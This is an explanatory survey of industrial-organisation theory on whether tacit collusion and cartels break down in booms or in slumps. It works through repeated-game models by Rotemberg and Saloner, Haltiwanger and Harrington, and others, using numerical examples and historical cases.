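# Whether collusion breaks down in booms or in slumps

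## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Firms collude when they act together to keep prices above, or output below, the competitive level. Some do it by explicit agreement, and economists call such a group a cartel. The best-known example is OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting states. Others make no agreement but understand that each of them earns more if nobody undercuts, which economists call tacit collusion. Most countries punish cartels, so members cannot ask a court to enforce their agreement. Any member could win customers by cutting its price slightly, but it holds back because it expects the others to cut theirs too, which would end the high prices.

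Economists have disagreed since the 1980s about when that restraint is most likely to fail. Some expect it to fail in booms, because a firm that undercuts its rivals when demand peaks captures far more business than it would in an ordinary year. Others expect it to fail in slumps, when a firm with idle plant and bills to pay is desperate for any sale and the collusive profits it would put at risk are small. Bernhardt and Rastad (2014), in *Country Cartels*, a theoretical study of cartels whose members are states, include both forces in a single model. García, Borrell and colleagues (2022), in *Managers' expectations, business cycles and cartels' life cycle*, review some four decades of theory and evidence and still describe the question as controversial and unsettled.

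### Collusion as a repeated game

Nearly all of the theory starts from the same small model. Two firms sell an identical product at the same constant cost per unit. A monopolist in their place would earn 100 each period, so if both charge the monopoly price and split the customers, they earn 50 each. Either firm could charge a penny less, take every customer and earn almost 100, so the temptation to undercut is a gain of almost 50. If the firms competed only once, they would undercut each other until price fell to cost and neither made a profit.

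But the firms meet again every period, and James Friedman showed in 1971 how this can keep them colluding. Each firm colludes as long as everyone has colluded so far, and if any firm cheats, they all compete permanently. A firm that cheats today is punished by earning nothing from next period on, instead of the 50 a period it would have earned by colluding.

To set the two against each other, the firm has to value future profit in today's terms. The discount factor, written δ, is the present value of one unit of profit received next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is low when interest rates are high or when a firm doubts that it will still be in the market next period. The punishment is therefore worth

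50δ + 50δ² + 50δ³ + … = 50δ/(1 − δ),

and collusion holds only if the temptation is no greater than this:

50 ≤ 50δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.5.

This is the sustainability condition. If δ is 0.5, the future losses are worth 25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on, which add up to 50. That equals the gain from cheating, so the firm is indifferent. If δ is 0.4, the losses add up to only about 33 and the firm cheats. If δ is 0.9, they add up to 450, far more than the firm would gain by cheating.

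A threshold of 0.5 is low. If the firms can respond to each other within a month, it corresponds to an interest rate of 100% a month. The threshold rises with the number of firms, because each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by cheating. With N firms it is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.67 for three firms and 0.9 for ten. The threshold is also higher if the punishment is temporary. If our two firms go back to colluding after two periods of competition, δ must be at least 0.62. If they go back after one period, no δ below 1 is high enough, since the cheat gains 50 now and loses 50 only later. This is why theorists usually assume that the punishment lasts forever. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, concede that an endless punishment is hard to believe in when an industry's members change over time, and they compensate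 by using lower values of δ in their examples.

The firms must also be willing to carry out the threat, and in this model they are. Once every firm expects the others to set price equal to cost, a firm that charges more sells nothing and a firm that charges less loses money on every unit, so no firm gains by departing from the punishment.

Now suppose that demand doubles permanently, so that the monopoly profit is 200. The temptation rises to 100, the loss rises to 100 a period, and the threshold for δ is still 0.5. In this simple setting, demand can therefore affect collusion only if it differs between today and later periods. The two leading theories disagree about which difference matters. Rotemberg and Saloner focus on a temporary peak in demand, which raises the temptation without changing the punishment. John Haltiwanger and Joseph Harrington (1991) focus on the expectation of falling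 demand, which reduces the punishment.

The condition so far doesn't explain why a firm with idle plant would cheat out of desperation. The firm pays for its factory whether it cheats or not, so the fixed cost cancels out of the temptation, and out of the punishment too as long as the firm stays in business. Desperation matters only with some further assumption, for instance that a firm values an extra unit of profit more when its profits are low. The claim that a firm has little left to lose in a slump fits the model as it stands, because it is about the size of the punishment.

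### The view that slumps are worse

Before these models existed, most specialists thought collusion broke down in slumps. The standard reference is F. M. Scherer's textbook *Industrial Market Structure and Economic Performance*. In the 1980 edition, Scherer wrote that it is when business turns bad that "price cutting runs most rampant among oligopolists with high fixed costs" (an oligopolist is one of a few large sellers in a market).

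Rotemberg and Saloner called this the folklore of their field and re-examined the three industries that Scherer had offered in support: rayon, steel and cement. The evidence on rayon was mainly that its price fell during the Great Depression, when prices in general were falling. Scherer himself had granted that steel producers mostly avoided widespread price-cutting up to 1968, apart from some episodes in the Depression, even while running at less than 65% of capacity between 1958 and 1962. Cement has a long enough record to need its own section. Scherer's summary of the statistical studies also gave the folklore little support. It reported that in a slump, concentrated industries (those with a few dominant sellers) cut their margins by less than industries with many small firms. If slumps broke collusion, one would expect concentrated industries to cut their margins by more.

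These are good objections to Scherer's examples, but they don't refute the view itself. Rotemberg and Saloner granted that one can build models in which recessions cause price wars, but they disputed that this is what actually happens.

Economists were slow to accept Rotemberg and Saloner's argument that price wars are likelier when demand is high. About fourteen years after they made it, Aiginger, Mueller and Weiss (1998), in *Objectives, Topics and Methods in Industrial Organization in the Nineties*, asked 114 experts, a sample they considered representative of Europe, how markets work. Bernhardt and Rastad, who put the number at 113, report that most of them believed price wars are likelier when demand is low. The poll shows only what experts believed, and some of them may have been repeating Scherer, but the belief had clearly survived the criticism of its best-known examples.

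It had also acquired a theory. In the two-firm example everyone sees at once who has cheated, but George Stigler had argued in 1964 that the main obstacle to collusion is secret price-cutting. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, added this obstacle to the repeated game. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not its rivals' output or the state of demand, so a low price may mean either weak demand or cheating. The firms settle on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all switch to ordinary competition, in which each produces whatever is best for itself given the others' output, and after a fixed number of periods they return to colluding. A firm that produces more than its share gains now but makes it likelier that the price will fall below the trigger, and the arrangement holds when that added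 risk cancels the gain. In the model it does hold, so nobody cheats and weak demand alone sets off every price war. The firms know this but must fight anyway, because if they let a low price pass, overproducing would carry no risk and each of them would start doing it. In Green and Porter's numerical illustration, which is close to Porter's estimates for American railroads in the 1880s, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each war lasts ten weeks, so about one breaks out every year.

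In this account, low demand sets off a price war only when firms cannot tell it apart from cheating. A recession that firms can observe need not set one off, so the theory gives only limited support to the view that collusion breaks down in slumps.

### Booms, price wars and margins

Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature arises because authors use the same words for different things. "Boom" causes the most confusion, since it can refer to the level of demand or to its direction. If an industry's monopoly profit runs 80, 100, 120, 100, 80 over five years, demand in the fourth year is above its average but falling. Someone who goes by the level will call that year a boom, while someone who goes by the direction will call it a slump, so they will see a price war in that year as evidence for different theories.

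The models define booms and recessions differently. Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, points out that Rotemberg and Saloner treat each period's demand as independent of the last. After a period of unusually high demand, the next period's demand will on average be lower, so their boom is also a time when firms expect demand to fall. Haltiwanger and Harrington, and later Fabra, call such a time a recession. Bagwell and Staiger (1997), in *Collusion over the Business Cycle*, define a boom as a phase of fast demand growth and a recession as a phase of slow growth, in which demand may still be rising.

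"Price war" is nearly as ambiguous. Green and Porter use it to mean a temporary return to competition. Rotemberg and Saloner use it to mean a lower collusive price. In their account, the firms see that the full monopoly price would tempt someone to cheat, so they set a price just low enough to remove the temptation, and they never stop colluding. García and colleagues note the difference, and their own data concern a third kind of event, the break-up of a cartel. A cartel that cut its price in every boom but never broke up would look weaker in booms to someone studying prices, but perfectly stable to someone counting break-ups.

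Collusion raises price relative to marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, so researchers would like to know the price–cost margin, which is price minus marginal cost, as a share of price. Firms do not publish their marginal costs, so researchers have traditionally subtracted payroll and materials from sales and divided the result by sales. This measure is biased when part of the payroll is fixed. Suppose a firm charges 10 for a product with a marginal cost of 6, and also pays 100 a year to staff it keeps however much it sells. The true margin is always 40%. In a slump the firm sells 50 units, takes in 500, spends 400 and shows a margin of 20%. In a boom it sells 100 units, takes in 1,000, spends 700 and shows 30%. The measured margin is half as high again in the boom, although the firm's pricing has not changed. Rotemberg and Saloner raise this point to defend their theory, since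 margins that rise in booms would otherwise count against it.

Even a perfect measure of the margin would not show whether collusion is weaker in booms or in slumps, because the monopoly price itself usually rises with demand. Bernhardt and Rastad illustrate the problem with a simple model in which two firms with no marginal costs choose how much to produce, and the price equals a demand level minus their total output. When the demand level is 12, perfect collusion gives a price of 6 and ordinary competition a price of 4. When it is 24, the prices are 12 and 8. If the firms collude perfectly in the slump and not at all in the boom, the price still rises from 6 to 8, and an observer who saw only the prices might well conclude that collusion had grown stronger.

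Bernhardt and Rastad therefore compare the cartel's output with what a monopolist would produce in the same conditions. In the example, that ratio rises from 1 in the slump to 1.33 in the boom, which shows a collapse of collusion that can't be seen in the price. In a real industry, the comparison requires estimates of demand and marginal cost, so many studies have to rely on prices or crude margins. A price rise in a boom is compatible with collusion of any strength, but a price fall is harder to explain without some weakening of collusion, unless costs fell at the same time or buyers became more sensitive to price.

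## Rotemberg and Saloner: why a temporary peak in demand strains collusion

Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986) keeps the repeated game of the previous section but lets demand vary from one period to the next. Every firm sees how high demand is before it sets its price. Green and Porter's firms fought price wars because they could not tell weak demand from cheating. Since firms in this model can tell the difference, a slump does not set off a price war, and collusion is harder to sustain in booms.

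### The model

In the model, n identical firms make the same product at a constant cost per unit. At the start of each period, the level of demand is drawn at random from the same distribution, regardless of what happened before. The firms observe this level and then set their prices simultaneously. The firm with the lowest price gets every customer, and firms that tie for the lowest price share them. Each firm learns what the others charged before the next period begins.

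Suppose n firms charge a collusive price that earns each π. A firm that undercuts by a penny takes the whole market and earns almost nπ, so the temptation to undercut is a gain of almost (n − 1)π. Monopoly profit rises with demand, so if the firms always charge the monopoly price, the temptation does too.

As before, a cheat loses its collusive profit in every later period. It doesn't know what demand will be in those periods, so it has to reckon with the average profit over all the levels that demand might take. If E[π] stands for that average, the punishment is

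K = δE[π] + δ²E[π] + … = δE[π]/(1 − δ).

Today's demand does not appear in K. A firm that cheats in a boom can expect to lose exactly as much as one that cheats in a slump. Collusion holds today if

(n − 1)π ≤ K, or π ≤ K/(n − 1).

K/(n − 1) is thus a constant ceiling on what each firm can earn per period by colluding. When demand is weak, each firm's share of monopoly profit is below the ceiling, and the firms charge the monopoly price. Above a cutoff level of demand, that share would exceed the ceiling and some firm would cheat, so the firms charge the highest price that keeps each firm's profit at the ceiling. As demand rises further, the firms sell more at any given price, so the price that yields this fixed profit falls.

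The ceiling depends on the prices it permits. K is an average over booms and slumps, so a lower price in booms reduces K, which lowers the ceiling and forces the boom price down again. According to Rotemberg and Saloner, this process settles at a cutoff between the lowest and the highest demand if δ exceeds 1 − 1/n, the threshold for an unchanging market, and demand varies enough. If the monopoly profit in the biggest boom is not far above the average, firms can sustain the monopoly price in every period and there is no cutoff. Where several cutoffs are possible, Rotemberg and Saloner assume that the firms achieve the highest one, which is the most profitable.

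### A worked example

Suppose two firms have no costs. Demand is 400(1 − p) in a slump and 800(1 − p) in a boom, where p is the price, and slumps and booms are equally likely. A price of 0.50 brings in the most revenue in both, so monopoly profit is 100 in a slump and 200 in a boom. Under full collusion each firm earns half of that, which is 50 in a slump, 100 in a boom and 75 on average.

The temptation in a boom is 100 and the punishment is 75δ/(1 − δ), so full collusion requires

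100 ≤ 75δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.571.

In a slump the temptation is only 50, and a δ of 0.4 would be enough. With steady demand the threshold was 0.5 in every period. Fluctuating demand makes collusion harder to sustain in the boom and easier in the slump, but the firms have to sustain it in both. The threshold therefore rises with the size of the swings. In *Tacit Collusion*, Ivaldi, Jullien, Rey and colleagues (2003) show that if demand is equally likely to be a fraction ε above or below its average, two firms need a δ of at least (1 + ε)/(2 + ε). Here ε is one third. If demand swung between nearly nothing and twice its average, the threshold would approach 0.667.

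Now let δ be 0.55. Under full collusion the punishment would be worth about 92, which is less than the boom temptation of 100, so the firms have to earn less in booms. It isn't enough for each to accept 92, because their average profit then falls to 71 and the punishment to 87. If each firm earns x in a boom, x has to satisfy

x ≤ (0.55/0.45) × (50 + x)/2, or x ≤ 78.6.

The two firms can therefore earn about 157 between them in a boom, instead of 200, by charging about 0.27. A price of 0.73 would also yield 157, but a cheat could then cut its price to 0.50 and take the full 200. In a slump they still charge 0.50. When demand doubles, the price falls by almost half and sales nearly triple, from 200 units to 585.

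A bigger boom would push the price lower still. Suppose demand reached 1,600(1 − p), but so rarely that the possibility hardly changed K. The firms could still share only about 157, so they would have to charge 0.11.

The outcome is sensitive to δ:

| δ | Price in a slump | Price in a boom | Joint profit in a boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.571 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 157 |
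| 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 118 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 100 |
| below 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The δ of 0.4 that was enough in a slump does not apply in the last row, because it assumed that the firms would collude fully in the next boom. At a δ of 0.5 they can earn no more in a boom than in a slump, and the sustainability condition only just holds in both. Ellison, in *Dynamic Competition*, a set of MIT lecture slides from 2022, derives the same result for any number of firms. If δ is below 0.5, the firms must cut the boom price further. That shrinks the punishment until they must cut the slump price too, which shrinks the punishment again, and this continues until no profit is left.

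Booms bring lower prices only in a narrow range of δ, which runs from 0.5 to 0.571 for two firms, from 0.667 to 0.727 for three, and from 0.9 to 0.923 for ten. Firms with a δ above the range charge the monopoly price in booms and slumps alike, and firms with a δ below it don't collude at all. Larger swings in demand widen the range, but at anything like ordinary interest rates, two firms that can respond to each other within a month would be far above it. The theory therefore applies best to industries with many firms, slow responses or punishments that don't last, where collusion is already close to failing.

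### Price wars in which nobody cheats

Because the firms lower the boom price in advance, none of them ever cheats or has to be punished, so someone studying the industry would find no broken agreements or retaliation. The firms are still colluding at 0.27, and they earn 157, whereas they would earn nothing under competition.

Adjusting the price to demand takes a good deal of coordination, because without an explicit agreement the firms must all arrive at the right price for every level of demand. Rotemberg and Saloner therefore consider a cruder variant, in which the firms can only charge the monopoly price or compete. When demand is above the cutoff, they all know that the monopoly price cannot hold. Each expects the others to compete, so it competes too. The price drops to cost and returns to the monopoly level once demand recedes. Customers would see an open price war, even though no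 firm has cheated.

Firms that earn nothing in booms also have less to lose by cheating in a slump. In the worked example, this prevents them from colluding in slumps too. At a δ of 0.55, two firms that competed in every boom would earn 25 a period on average, so the punishment would be worth 31, less than the slump temptation of 50. The variant confines price wars to booms only if booms are rarer. Suppose that one period in ten is a boom and δ is 0.6. Full collusion fails in the boom because the temptation is 100 and the punishment is 82.5. If the firms give up on colluding in booms, the punishment is still 67.5, which exceeds the slump temptation of 50, so they charge 0.50 in slumps and compete only in booms.

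Rotemberg and Saloner use this variant to interpret the American car market of 1955. They also compare their theory with the history of a railway cartel that operated between Chicago and New York in the 1880s, which Robert Porter had studied with Green and Porter's theory in mind. By Porter's estimates, the worst price wars happened in 1881, 1884 and 1885. Those were also the three years between 1880 and 1886 when the railways carried the most wheat out of Chicago. Low freight rates could have caused the heavy traffic, so Rotemberg and Saloner looked for independent signs of demand. The railways got more business when ice kept ships off the Great Lakes and when the harvest was large. The ice lasted longest in 1881 and 1885. It lasted equally long in 1883 and 1884, but the harvest was 12% smaller in 1883, and the price war came only in 1884.

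This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 1881 harvest was the smallest of the seven, so Rotemberg and Saloner need the ice to explain the price war of 1881 and the harvest to explain the peace of 1883. With two indicators and only seven years, one can fit many patterns. They had reason to doubt the rival explanation, that unexpectedly low demand set off the wars, because Porter's own estimates did not support it, but they had not established their own explanation.

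In most real markets firms can see some changes in demand and not others, so both theories could apply at once. Rotemberg and Saloner asked whether a hidden drop in demand is more likely to start a price war when everyone knows that demand is generally high, but they found the problem too difficult to solve. Ellison expects booms to strain collusion even when some changes in demand are hidden. He thinks the details of the model determine whether the strain would appear as lower margins, more frequent price wars or both.

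### Rising costs, quantities and differentiated products

With constant costs, a firm that cheats will serve the whole market. If its marginal cost rises with output, it stops selling when the next unit would cost more than the price. Rotemberg and Saloner work through a case with five firms and a δ of 0.7, in which each firm's marginal cost is a third of its output. As demand grows, the price first rises with the monopoly price and then falls, as in the basic model, but eventually it rises again.

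The second rise begins once customers want more than a cheat would choose to sell. With these costs and a price of 30, a cheat would sell at most 90 units, for a profit of 1,350. If customers want 95 units at that price, each firm earns about 510 by complying, so the temptation, or extra profit from cheating, is about 840. If they want 110 units, a complying firm earns about 579 and the temptation drops to 771. Because extra demand now raises the profit from complying but not the profit from cheating, the firms can raise the price somewhat without making cheating worthwhile.

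The result also changes if firms choose how much to produce and let the market set the price. A cheat then exceeds its share while the others' output stays the same. The punishment is ordinary competition in quantities, which leaves every firm with some profit. In Bernhardt and Rastad's market, the demand level is 12 in a slump and 24 in a boom. A firm that exceeds its share gains 2.25 in the slump and 9 in the boom, so collusion is again harder to sustain in the boom. If the two demand levels are equally likely and δ is 0.55, full collusion fails in the boom, and the firms have to expand output until the price is about 11.25, below the monopoly price of 12. That is still nearly double the slump price of 6. In Rotemberg and Saloner's own example, too, the price always rises with demand, but its ratio to the monopoly price falls once demand passes a certain level.

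Rotemberg and Saloner also argue that when firms choose quantities, higher demand need not increase the temptation to cheat. Their counterexample assumes a constant elasticity of demand, so a 1% price cut always raises sales by the same percentage. The monopoly price is then the same in booms and slumps. They reason that a firm that cheats and drives the price down wins the same number of extra sales in either, but in a boom it accepts the lower price on a larger volume of existing sales, so it gains less.

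These assumptions conflict. If a price cut brings the same number of extra sales in both states, those sales are a smaller percentage of the total in the boom, so the elasticity is not constant and the monopoly price is higher. If the elasticity is constant, a boom that doubles sales at every price also doubles the extra sales from a price cut, and so doubles the temptation to cheat. The reasoning does hold for firms that keep their price fixed while demand rises by the same number of units at every price. In Bernhardt and Rastad's market, if the price stays at 6 while the demand level rises from 12 to 14, the gain from cheating falls from 2.25 to 1. Firms that choose quantities can therefore let the price rise in a boom even after full collusion has become impossible.

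Differentiated products can also make prices rise in a boom, even when firms set prices directly. Some customers stay with the brand they prefer when a rival is slightly cheaper, so competition does not push the price down to cost. Lambertini and Marattin (2021), in *On Prices' Cyclical Behaviour in Oligopolistic Markets*, compare the price just before a boom breaks up a cartel with the competitive price just after. In their model, if two firms have no costs and their products are halfway between unrelated and identical, the collusive price is half the demand level and the competitive price is a third of it. If a boom raises the demand level by more than half, the price therefore rises even though collusion has ended completely. They warn that a competition authority could find it very hard to tell from such a price rise whether the firms had started to collude again.

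### Business cycles and expectations of demand

Rotemberg and Saloner suggested that this behaviour could also amplify business cycles. If consumers merely shift their spending from one industry to another, the first should shrink as the second grows, yet in a boom most industries grow together. Rotemberg and Saloner describe an economy in which a competitive industry uses an oligopoly's product as an input. When spending shifts towards the oligopoly, its members have to cut their price, so the competitive industry buys more of the input and expands as well. Their evidence included regressions in which cement prices fell when the economy grew faster, and data from 20 American manufacturing industries. When employment was high, wages rose relative to the industry's own prices in seven of the ten more concentrated industries but in only three of the other ten, which fits price-cutting by oligopolies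 in booms. Later work has made the macroeconomic claim look doubtful. Afrouzi (2016), in *Endogenous Firm Competition and the Cyclicality of Markups*, points out that in the usual models output starts falling back as soon as a boom has begun, so firms in a boom always expect worse times ahead. In the data, output keeps rising for a while after most shocks. When Afrouzi adjusted a model of collusion to reproduce this pattern for the United States, margins rose in booms. In the version published in 2024, Afrouzi and Caloi again conclude that whether margins rise or fall depends on this feature of output.

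K, the future profit a firm loses by cheating, is constant only because the model assumes that expected future demand is unrelated to current demand, as *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) observes. How restrictive this assumption is depends on the length of a period, which in these models is the time rivals need to respond. If they can respond within a month, a two-year boom covers 24 periods, and a firm that cheats in the first month risks its profits in the other 23. The assumption is more reasonable for a single large order or a spell of unusual weather. *Collusion over the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger) accordingly interprets Rotemberg and Saloner's result as one about transitory demand shocks. Complete independence may not be necessary, since *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports that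 Kandori (1991) found prices can still move against demand when demand is correlated from one period to the next.

Rotemberg and Saloner acknowledged the importance of this assumption in their conclusion, writing that if firms also knew future demand would be high, the threat of losing those future profits might be enough to keep them colluding today. In the worked example, if demand stayed at 800(1 − p) permanently and δ were still 0.55, a firm that cheated would gain 100 once and lose 100 in every later period. Those losses would have a present value of about 122, which exceeds the gain, so the two firms could charge 0.50 instead of 0.27.

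## Haltiwanger and Harrington: why the expected direction of demand matters

Rotemberg and Saloner assumed that a firm's prospects are the same in a boom as in a slump. In a business cycle, however, firms usually expect sales to keep moving in their current direction. Haltiwanger and Harrington therefore let both the temptation to cheat and the punishment for it vary over the cycle. In their model the temptation is greatest when demand is highest, but firms find it hardest to collude once demand is about to fall, because they then have less future profit to lose.

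### A cycle that firms can foresee

As before, the firms make an identical product at a constant cost, set prices, and respond to cheating by competing permanently. But demand now follows a fixed cycle that repeats forever, rising to a single peak and then falling to a trough, and the firms know the whole path in advance. The rise and the fall can differ in length and steepness.

If a cycle lasts T periods and π₁, π₂ and so on are a firm's collusive profits in the periods after it cheats, the punishment is

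K = (δπ₁ + δ²π₂ + … + δᵀπ_T)/(1 − δᵀ).

The bracket on the left is the profit lost over one full cycle, and the division accounts for all later cycles. Unlike in Rotemberg and Saloner's model, K depends on where in the cycle the firm cheats.

Suppose there are two firms, δ is 0.6, and each firm's share of the monopoly profit runs 50, 100, 150, 100 and then repeats. With two firms, the temptation equals a firm's own share. A firm that cheats at the peak gives up 100 in the next period, then 50, then 100, then 150, and so on. The punishment is therefore

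(0.6 × 100 + 0.36 × 50 + 0.216 × 100 + 0.1296 × 150)/(1 − 0.1296) ≈ 137.

The same calculation for each period gives:

| Period | Temptation | Punishment | Lowest δ for full collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trough | 50 | 163 | 0.31 |
| Demand rising | 100 | 172 | 0.45 |
| Peak | 150 | 137 | 0.62 |
| Demand falling | 100 | 128 | 0.55 |

The last column shows how patient the firms must be to charge the monopoly price in each period, provided they also charge it in all the others. To charge it throughout the cycle, they need a δ of 0.62, compared with 0.5 if demand never changed.

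Demand is the same in the second and fourth rows, and so is the temptation. But a firm that cheats while demand is rising next loses the peak profit of 150, while a firm that cheats while demand is falling next loses only 50. Both lose the same total over a full cycle, but earlier losses count for more, so the punishment is 172 when demand is rising and 128 when it is falling. Haltiwanger and Harrington's central result is that, at the same level of demand, collusion is weaker when demand is falling.

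The difference shrinks as firms become more patient. With the same four profits and a δ of 0.9, the punishment is 925 on the way up and 875 on the way down, a gap of about 5%. This gap would still matter with ten firms. Each could gain nine times its own share by cheating, so the temptation would be 900, which is less than the punishment on the way up but more than the punishment on the way down. Their main difficulty would be the peak, though, where the temptation is 1,350 and the punishment only 878. The direction of demand therefore matters most when firms heavily discount the later part of the cycle, either because they are impatient or because the cycle is long.

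### Whether the weakest point is the peak

Later authors describe this result differently. Fabra reports that firms in the model find it harder to collude when demand is falling, while Bernhardt and Rastad report that "collusion is hardest to support at the peak of a cycle". The second description fits the cycle above, since at a δ of 0.6 full collusion fails only at the peak.

In some cycles, though, collusion is weakest just after the peak. Suppose each firm's share runs 60, 100, 150, 145, 50, 40, so demand stays high for one period after the peak and then collapses. With δ still at 0.6, the punishment at the peak is 143, slightly less than the temptation of 150. One period later the temptation is almost as large, at 145, but the punishment is only 93, because the worst part of the cycle comes next.

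Full collusion can also fail after the peak. If the shares run 10, 100, 98, 96, it holds at the peak, where the temptation is 100 and the punishment is 125. It fails only in the last period before the drop, where the temptation is 96 and the punishment is 87.

Collusion cannot be at its weakest while demand is still rising, as long as firms have ample capacity. For any period on the way up, consider the last period of the cycle in which demand is at least as high. That period lies at or beyond the peak, and the temptation to cheat there is at least as great. The punishment is also smaller, because a firm that cheats then loses the worst part of the cycle first, whereas a firm that cheats on the way up loses the best part first. In the six-period cycle, for example, the last period with demand of at least 100 is the one of 145. A firm that cheats in the rising period of 100 first loses 150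 and 145, whereas a firm that cheats at 145 first loses 50, 40, 60 and 100.

The two descriptions differ mainly because of how the authors classify the peak. Haltiwanger and Harrington, like Fabra, classify periods by whether demand is rising or falling, so they count the peak as the first period of the recession. By that definition, collusion is hardest in recessions in every cycle in the model, and hardest at the peak in some. Neither description means that collusion is weakest when demand is low, since the trough is the safest period in the first example, with a temptation of 50 and a punishment of 163.

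### Prices over the cycle

When full collusion fails in some period, the firms can lower the price in advance, as in Rotemberg and Saloner's model. Suppose again that demand grows and shrinks in the same proportion at every price, so that the monopoly price is always 0.50. In the four-period cycle, the highest prices that two firms can sustain are:

| δ | Trough | Demand rising | Peak | Demand falling |
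|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

At a δ of 0.55, the firms charge 0.50 when demand is rising, but only 0.35 when it has fallen back to the same level. At that δ, the price also moves against demand more often in the recession than in the boom. As demand falls, the price rises twice, from 0.21 to 0.35 and then to 0.50. As demand rises, the price stays at 0.50 at first and drops only at the peak. Haltiwanger and Harrington found the same asymmetry in their numerical simulations, where prices were countercyclical for a range of discount factors, and more strongly so in recessions than in booms.

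A price cut in one period also weakens collusion in the period before it. In the six-period cycle, the firms could almost sustain the monopoly price at the peak if they also charged it afterwards. But they have to cut the price just after the peak, which leaves them less to lose by cheating at the peak, so they have to cut it there too. At a δ of 0.6, they charge 0.22 at the peak and 0.18 in the next period. Each earns 104 at the peak instead of 150, and the lowest price comes one period after the highest demand.

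Collusive prices behave differently when the monopoly price itself changes over the cycle. Knittel and Lepore (2006), in *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, borrow the demand function from Haltiwanger and Harrington's simulations. At a price of p, customers buy θ − 400p units, and Knittel and Lepore let θ rise from 100 at the trough to 200 at the peak. The monopoly price is θ/800, so it doubles from 0.125 to 0.25. In theory, collusive prices can then move with demand or against it, depending on how patient the firms are. Patient firms charge the monopoly price throughout, so their prices rise and fall with demand. Impatient firms have to hold their prices down when demand is high, and if they are impatient enough, their prices move against demand.

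Comparing prices on two dates with equal demand, one when demand is rising and one when it is falling, avoids this problem. If costs are also equal, the monopoly price is the same on both dates, so a lower price when demand is falling suggests weaker collusion. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, found this pattern in the margins of the Chicago railway cartel while it was stable, although they attribute its breakdowns to unexpected shocks in the grain market.

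### When demand is uncertain

Few firms know the path of demand years ahead. Two later models make demand partly random, and their results at first seem to conflict.

Kandori (1991), in *Correlated Demand Shocks and Price Wars During Booms*, let demand in Rotemberg and Saloner's model be correlated from one period to the next. Prices still move against demand, provided the discount factor and the number of firms satisfy a certain condition. Bernhardt and Rastad explain that current demand affects the temptation to cheat more than it affects expected future profits.

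In the previous section's example, two firms each earn 50 in a slump and 100 in a boom. If each state now has an 80% chance of lasting into the next period, the punishment at a δ of 0.55 changes from 92 in both states to 104 in a boom and 79 in a slump. A boom therefore adds 25 to the punishment but 50 to the temptation, so collusion is still harder to sustain in a boom. Persistence helps the firms by lowering the δ they need to collude fully from 0.571 to 0.54, but if δ is between 0.50 and 0.54, they still have to cut the price in booms.

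In Bagwell and Staiger's *Collusion over the Business Cycle*, demand instead switches at random between fast-growth booms and slow-growth recessions. The level of demand has no effect of its own, because higher demand today raises current profit and expected future profits in the same proportion. As Knittel and Lepore note, the firms therefore charge one price in all boom periods and another in all recession periods.

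How the collusive price in booms compares with the price in recessions depends on whether growth tends to continue. If growth rates are positively correlated, so that fast growth now makes fast growth next period more likely, the price is at least as high in booms as in recessions. If they are negatively correlated, the price is at least as high in recessions as in booms.

For example, suppose two firms have a δ of 0.51, demand grows by 10% a period in booms and shrinks by 10% in recessions, and each phase has an 80% chance of continuing. In a boom, the firms expect enough growth to sustain the monopoly price of 0.50, while in a recession they can sustain only 0.34. If each phase instead had an 80% chance of ending after one period, they could sustain 0.50 in a recession but only 0.43 in a boom, because in a boom they would expect demand to shrink next.

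Bagwell and Staiger also found that the gap between boom and recession prices widens when recessions last longer or booms are shorter. In the example with lasting phases, recessions last five periods on average. If they lasted ten, the recession price would fall from 0.34 to 0.21, while the boom price would stay at 0.50. A firm in a long recession has to wait longer for good times, so the threat of losing them deters it less.

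When the strain appears also depends on whether firms foresee the recession. In Haltiwanger and Harrington's cycle they do, so the punishment for cheating starts to shrink before demand falls. If nobody foresees the recession, the punishment shrinks only when demand falls, and by then the temptation to cheat is usually smaller too. A peak followed by a surprise collapse should therefore put less strain on collusion than a peak that everyone recognises as one.

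### Current temptation and expected future profit

The four models differ mainly in what firms expect after a period of high demand, although Kandori's result seems to favour Rotemberg and Saloner, while Bagwell and Staiger's seems to favour Haltiwanger and Harrington. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms expect demand to return to its average in the next period. In Kandori's, it tends to return more gradually. At the peak of Haltiwanger and Harrington's cycle, firms know demand is about to fall. In all three cases, firms are strongly tempted to undercut each other and expect demand to fall, which makes collusion harder to sustain.

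Firms expect further growth in the upswing of Haltiwanger and Harrington's cycle, and in a lasting boom of the kind Bagwell and Staiger describe, so they have more to lose if collusion breaks down. In Rotemberg and Saloner's boom, firms expect demand to fall, so Haltiwanger and Harrington would call it a recession.

Rotemberg and Woodford state the underlying principle in *Markups and the Business Cycle* (1991), which is that competition is fiercest when current demand is strong relative to the discounted value of future profits. In the simplest version of their model, the ratio of price to marginal cost depends only on the relation between these two. For two firms making identical products, full collusion requires each firm's future profits to be worth at least as much as its profit today.

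The same test applies when a temporary surge comes during a lasting boom. In the example with lasting phases, a firm's future profits in a boom are worth 1.11 times its current share, so the firms can sustain the monopoly price through a rare one-period surge that raises their profit by up to 11%. A larger surge would force them to cut the price, even though they expected demand to keep growing. In a recession they have no such margin, so even a small surge would force the price down further.

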